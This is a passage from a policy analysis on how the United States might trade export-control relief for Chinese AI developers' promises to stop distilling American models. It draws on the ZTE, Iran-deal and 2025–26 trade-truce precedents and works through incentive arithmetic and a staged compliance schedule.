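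The two distillation bills would add to the problem because neither has a procedure for removing a name. A developer could probably negotiate more easily before BIS listed it than afterwards.

### ZTE and the overdue inspections

ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, pleaded guilty in March 2017 to illegally shipping American technology to Iran. The US Commerce Department suspended part of the penalty, a seven-year ban on receiving American exports, as long as ZTE kept to the settlement. In April 2018 the department found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees responsible, and activated the ban. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks.

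Under a second settlement in June, ZTE had to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, replace its board and let a compliance team chosen by Commerce work inside the company for ten years. Commerce lifted the ban on 13 July, once ZTE had paid the fine and funded the escrow. The Senate voted to restore the ban, but negotiators dropped the provision from that year's defence bill. ZTE survived, and Commerce isn't publicly known to have activated the ban again.

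The snapback worked in that Commerce caught a false report and acted on it. But the penalty was so severe that President Trump said it was costing too many jobs in China, and it lasted only three months. Escrow would have been useful from the start, because it lets officials take money for a moderate breach without shutting a company down.

BIS's October 2022 policy on overdue end-use checks was gentler. BIS put a company that missed the first 60-day deadline only on the Unverified List, which makes American goods harder to obtain. It would start moving the company to the Entity List if the check still hadn't happened after another 60 days.

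In December 2022, BIS removed about 25 Chinese companies from the Unverified List after China allowed the checks. It moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List because Russia had not allowed them. In August 2023, BIS removed another 27 Chinese companies from the Unverified List.

The policy probably worked because everyone knew which act would bring relief and roughly how long they had. Distillation is harder to handle this way because nobody can observe a developer not distilling, whereas an inspector can complete a visit in a day. An agreement could still set similarly short deadlines for easily observed steps, such as handing over a list of datasets.

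### The Iran nuclear agreement

Iran and six world powers agreed in July 2015 that Iran would limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Most of the relief came only on 16 January 2016, after international inspectors confirmed that Iran had shipped out nearly all its enriched uranium, removed about two thirds of its centrifuges and disabled the core of a reactor.

The agreement also had a snapback clause. If any party complained to the UN Security Council of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep the relief. Russia or China could normally have vetoed new sanctions, but vetoing this vote would have brought the old ones back.

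The United States left the agreement in May 2018, even though inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the agreement's main limits. It restored its own sanctions over the next six months, and Iran began exceeding the limits on uranium in 2019. Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback in August 2025, and the UN sanctions returned a month later.

In the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, verification before relief worked well at the beginning, and the snapback eventually worked as intended, but it protected only the countries giving relief. Iran could press the United States to keep its side only by resuming what it had promised to stop. A Chinese developer would be in much the same position, and would reasonably want to know what happens if it complies and the United States changes its mind.

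### Export controls as bargaining chips, 2025–2026

China restricted exports of seven rare earth elements in April 2025. In May the United States restricted chip-design software, jet engines and ethane. The two governments reached a framework agreement on 24 June, and on 2 July the software company Synopsys received a letter that immediately lifted its restrictions, according to HSF Kramer. Restrictions on engines and ethane ended at about the same time. American guidance against using Huawei's AI chips stayed in force. The exchange was quick because both sides were undoing recent, easily identified measures, and it did not address older disputes about export controls.

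A larger truce followed that autumn, and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of it. In September 2026 the governments agreed to extend it by two months, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026).

China matched the extension. It continued to suspend a ban on exporting items with military uses to 16 American entities, but exporters must still apply for a licence for each sale, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). It also continued to suspend a ban on 11 American firms trading with China or making new investments there. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) reports that Chinese companies must apply before dealing with those firms too. China has therefore replaced outright bans with applications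 that it can refuse one at a time, and BIS could do something similar for a distiller.

The truce has held, but it has delivered less than American officials wanted. Rare earth shipments remain far below their level before the trade war escalated, and China has made only a fraction of the non-soybean farm purchases it promised, according to Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*, a reposted news story. Short extensions keep both sides talking, but they also let each side do the minimum until the next deadline.

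### Who should move first?

Offering **relief first** is the quickest approach, but also the one that can most easily gain nothing in return. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell high-end chips to China if the US government received 25% of the revenue, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025). Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that he had secured a trade truce in October without offering chips, and that he seemed to have received nothing from China for offering them in December. The same offer to Moonshot or Alibaba would give them no reason to stop distilling unless they expected to lose something later.

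There is still a case for a small opening gesture, because a developer that lists its improperly obtained answers gives its accusers evidence, and it won't do that if it could be designated the following week.

Requiring **compliance first**, before any penalty is eased, protects the United States best. ZTE accepted this order because the alternative was closing down. A developer that has only been threatened with penalties has less reason to accept it, especially as it would give up its training data months before learning whether the US government would keep its word.

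A step-for-step exchange limits how much each side can lose at any point. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told The Straits Times that the two governments might want to start with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, to show results and build trust. For distillation, an easy first step could be the use of real names on accounts in return for a delay in designations.

This approach needs more agreement in advance than the others. The Business Times' *The tough AI questions looming over the Trump-Xi summit* notes that the countries would have to agree on what counts as improper distillation and on how to gather and confirm evidence of it. Without that agreement, they would argue at every step about whether the previous one had happened. The approach still looks like the best of the three, provided that the first relief is only a pause in threatened penalties and that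 larger benefits follow only after evidence of compliance.

### How much relief must stay revocable?

A developer has a reason to comply if it expects to lose more by cheating than it would gain. Suppose G is its gain from cheating, p is the probability that someone detects the breach, and R is the value of the relief it would then lose. Compliance pays when:

p × R > G

If cheating is worth 100 and the chance of detection is 40%, then R, the relief that can still be withdrawn, must be worth more than 100 / 0.4 = 250 to deter it. If the whole package of relief is worth 600, less than 350 of it can be irreversible. Irreversible relief, such as chips that have already been delivered, doesn't deter cheating because it can't be withdrawn.

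| Chance of detection | Relief that must stay revocable | Relief that can be irreversible, out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | More than 500 | Less than 100 |
| 40% | More than 250 | Less than 350 |
| 80% | More than 125 | Less than 475 |

Better detection therefore lets the United States grant more relief. Relief that the developer expects but hasn't yet received also counts towards R.

The simple condition assumes that compliant developers never lose their relief. In reality the panel might wrongly find a breach, with probability f, or Washington might withdraw the relief for its own reasons. If b is the probability that Washington keeps its promise to a developer it believes is complying, the condition becomes:

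b × (p − f) × R > G

If the developer trusts Washington completely and faces a 10% chance of a wrongful finding, the relief at stake must exceed 100 / 0.3, or about 333. If it sees only a 50% chance that Washington will keep its promise, this threshold doubles to about 667. That is more than the entire package, so complying is no longer worthwhile even if all the relief is revocable. Making the tests fairer or the promise more believable could achieve more than offering more chips.

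The 100 is arbitrary. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives a very rough sense of the real gain. It estimates that Chinese AI is six or seven months behind American AI, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if Chinese developers couldn't follow American ones closely. The difference of about seven months also reflects published research, espionage and other ways of learning from the leader, so distillation alone should be worth less.

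Suppose that restoring Moonshot's overseas computing would save it six months, roughly the delay that people familiar with the company expect without it. With a 40% chance of detection, cheating would carry an expected loss of 2.4 months. The threat of losing that computing would then deter Moonshot only if distillation saved it less than 2.4 months. This comparison is inconclusive because it sets one company's release schedule against a whole country's lag, but it suggests that even very valuable relief could fail to deter cheating when detection is poor.

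### A four-stage schedule

The schedule below is an example for one developer that signs the draft promise described earlier. The neutral panel would have to confirm the evidence before each stage began.

| Stage and earliest start | Evidence required | Relief | Response to organised cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Signing | Signed promise and a deposit in escrow | Commerce and the Treasury hold off distillation designations | They resume the designations |
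| 2. Month 3 | List of barred answers and affected models, sealed data, and a baseline count from providers | Six-month permission for one overseas data centre, and an account for older American models in the developer's own name | BIS withdraws the permission and the provider closes the account |
| 3. Month 9 | Lower suspicious traffic at all the main providers, clean random checks, and one new model that passes tests on its weights | More rented computing, renewable every six months, and suspension of any distillation penalty | The penalty returns after 30 days unless Commerce decides to keep it suspended, and rented computing stops |
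| 4. Month 24 | At least one more model that passes, and 12 months without a finding of breach | An end to the distillation penalty, return of the deposit and, if Washington is willing, small batches of chips | BIS stops the remaining chips and rented computing and begins a new listing |

If the irreversible relief in stage 4 is worth 200 out of 600 on the scale used above, the developer still has 400 to lose. That is enough to deter cheating if the chance of detection is 40% and the chance of a wrongful finding is 10%. BIS would have to keep the computing permissions renewable after month 24, because otherwise the deterrent would disappear when the schedule ends.

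Minor breaches need smaller responses than those in the table. If a dataset list is late, the next stage could be delayed by the same number of days. If three engineers used a reseller without their employer's knowledge, the developer could close the accounts, report what the engineers collected and lose part of its deposit. The responses in the table should apply when managers organised the collection or hid it from the panel.

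The panel's 135-day procedure is too slow to stop a campaign on its own. At the 1.6 million exchanges a day that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, a developer could collect 216 million exchanges in that time. Providers should therefore close suspicious accounts immediately. The panel could also delay the developer's next stage if its initial review of the complaint finds a credible case. A provider's complaint alone shouldn't be enough, because a provider such as Anthropic competes with these companies and could otherwise delay a rival's access to computing just by complaining.

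American officials can't promise everything in the table either. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would each have to decide whether to offer the accounts in stage 2, and Anthropic currently refuses Chinese-owned companies. If none of them agreed, stage 2 could offer only computing. The schedule also covers only penalties for distillation. Zhipu and SenseTime are on the Entity List for other reasons, so keeping a promise about distillation wouldn't get either company removed.

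### Should security controls be for sale?

If chips or computing can help China's military, a company's decision to stop using false accounts is a weak reason to supply them. The Business Times opinion article *The Trump-Xi truce stops at AI; who gets caught in the middle?* argues that the US and Chinese governments can bargain over tariffs and rare earths but not AI capability, because both think it determines their relative power. In August 2025, Trump let Nvidia and AMD sell some chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) criticised the deal for muddling security with trade and doing nothing about the security concerns.

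Nationally, a large amount of computing is at stake. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, models two American policies. Under a transactional policy, which lets Chinese companies rent computing through large American cloud providers, the American advantage peaks at 7 times China's available computing in 2027 and falls to 3 or 5 times by 2030. Strict enforcement, including an end to H200 licences, raises the advantage to 12 times in 2027. By 2030 it would be 5 to 17 times, depending mainly on how many chips China can make itself.

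These estimates are for the whole of China. Allowing one developer to use one data centre would have a much smaller effect, but if every large developer qualified, the schedule would begin to resemble the transactional policy. A cap on the total computing power available to all participants would limit this.

The objection is strongest against delivering chips, which the schedule could leave out. It could also leave out computing and offer only relief from distillation penalties and perhaps access to models. That would be much easier to defend, because the United States would be lifting a penalty for conduct the developer had stopped. But it might be too little to change what Moonshot or Alibaba does, since computing is probably what they want most. Without offering computing, the United States would have to rely more on providers' defences, or on penalties severe enough that avoiding them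 is a substantial benefit.

### Compliant companies and collective penalties

The November computing rule applies to Chinese companies whether or not they have distilled anything. The House bill, H.R. 8283, targets distillers, but the interagency committee would also vote on whether to list affiliates at least half owned by an identified company. A cloud subsidiary could therefore be listed for distillation by a separate AI laboratory in the same group.

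Collective penalties also weaken the reason to comply. Suppose ten developers receive relief only if all ten keep their promises, and each has an independent 90% chance of doing so:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

A developer that is sure it will comply still has only about a 39% chance that all nine others will too. It would give up the gains from distillation for relief that it would probably lose because another developer failed to comply.

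Supporters of collective penalties could reasonably reply that a banned developer can work through an affiliate or buy data from another Chinese company, and that pressure on the whole industry gives Beijing a reason to police it. But the draft promise already covers affiliates and data suppliers, so officials can punish the corporate group responsible for a breach without punishing its competitors. They could also offer Beijing a separate benefit, such as fewer extra checks on Chinese customers, if it shuts down resellers and answers complaints on time.

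### Would a Chinese developer believe the promise?

There are several reasons to doubt that the United States would keep a promise to ease penalties. It left the Iran agreement while Iran was broadly complying, and it issued the November computing rule three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Guo Shan of Hutong Research says that "the room for Trump to deliver whatever he promised has declined" since the Democrats won Congress. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* predicts that Congress will add more export controls to the annual defence bill, and that both Trump and his successor will find it hard to restrict Chinese AI while improving relations with Beijing.

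Ma (2026) reported in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* that Chinese experts interviewed for the Global Times urged Washington to stop using new restrictions as bargaining leverage. To them, a penalty imposed shortly before talks and lifted in exchange for a concession looks like a reason to expect another next year.

Americans have reason for distrust too, given the slow rare earth shipments. China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was also due to expire in late November, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, and its commerce ministry had just threatened countermeasures against the new chip rules. A developer in Beijing could keep its promise in full and still lose its relief from penalties because of a dispute over minerals.

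BIS could fix some of this by writing each permission for a fixed period, listing the grounds for withdrawing it, and agreeing to give the panel's finding as its reason. It could also keep distillation relief out of the trade truce so that the two don't expire together. If Washington withdrew relief without a finding of breach, the developer should get its deposit back and be free to leave the agreement, though its data would stay sealed until open complaints were resolved.

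None of this binds Congress, and BIS can generally suspend or revoke a licence whatever it has said before. A developer might reasonably ask for something it can keep, such as a small batch of chips earlier in the schedule. The incentive condition allows this, but the amount it allows falls as the developer's trust in Washington falls. If the developer thinks there is a 75% chance that Washington will keep its promise, and the detection rate and risk of a wrongful finding are unchanged, about 444 of the 600 must stay revocable, so it could keep only about 156. The developers that trust Washington least would want the most irreversible relief, and giving it to them would also be riskiest.

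### Trade pressure and a wider AI agreement

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes a much larger bargain. The article appeared in Lawfare on 6 October, after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development of the most advanced AI. It argues that China won't accept a slowdown agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal.

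That argument also applies to distillation. If ChinaTalk's estimate is roughly right, ceasing to learn from American models altogether would leave China about twice as far behind. Beijing would have little reason to enforce a promise to stop unless it received something valuable or faced a serious threat.

A trade threat would give China more to lose by breaking an agreement, and the United States could withdraw it without delivering any chips. But it would affect companies that have nothing to do with AI, and China has already shown that it can respond by restricting rare earths. It would also do little to improve detection, so the United States might have to decide whether to start a trade war over a watermark test that the two countries interpret differently. A threat on that scale suits an agreement about slowing AI development better than a dispute about one company's training data.

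ChinaTalk doubts that the United States needs China's agreement to slow AI development. If American companies released new models later, Chinese developers would have less to learn from and would slow down too. Successful enforcement against distillation would weaken that effect, because Chinese developers would be further behind at the start but would depend less on each new American release. A government that wanted to slow its own companies might therefore have more need of an agreement with China if it also wanted to stop distillation.
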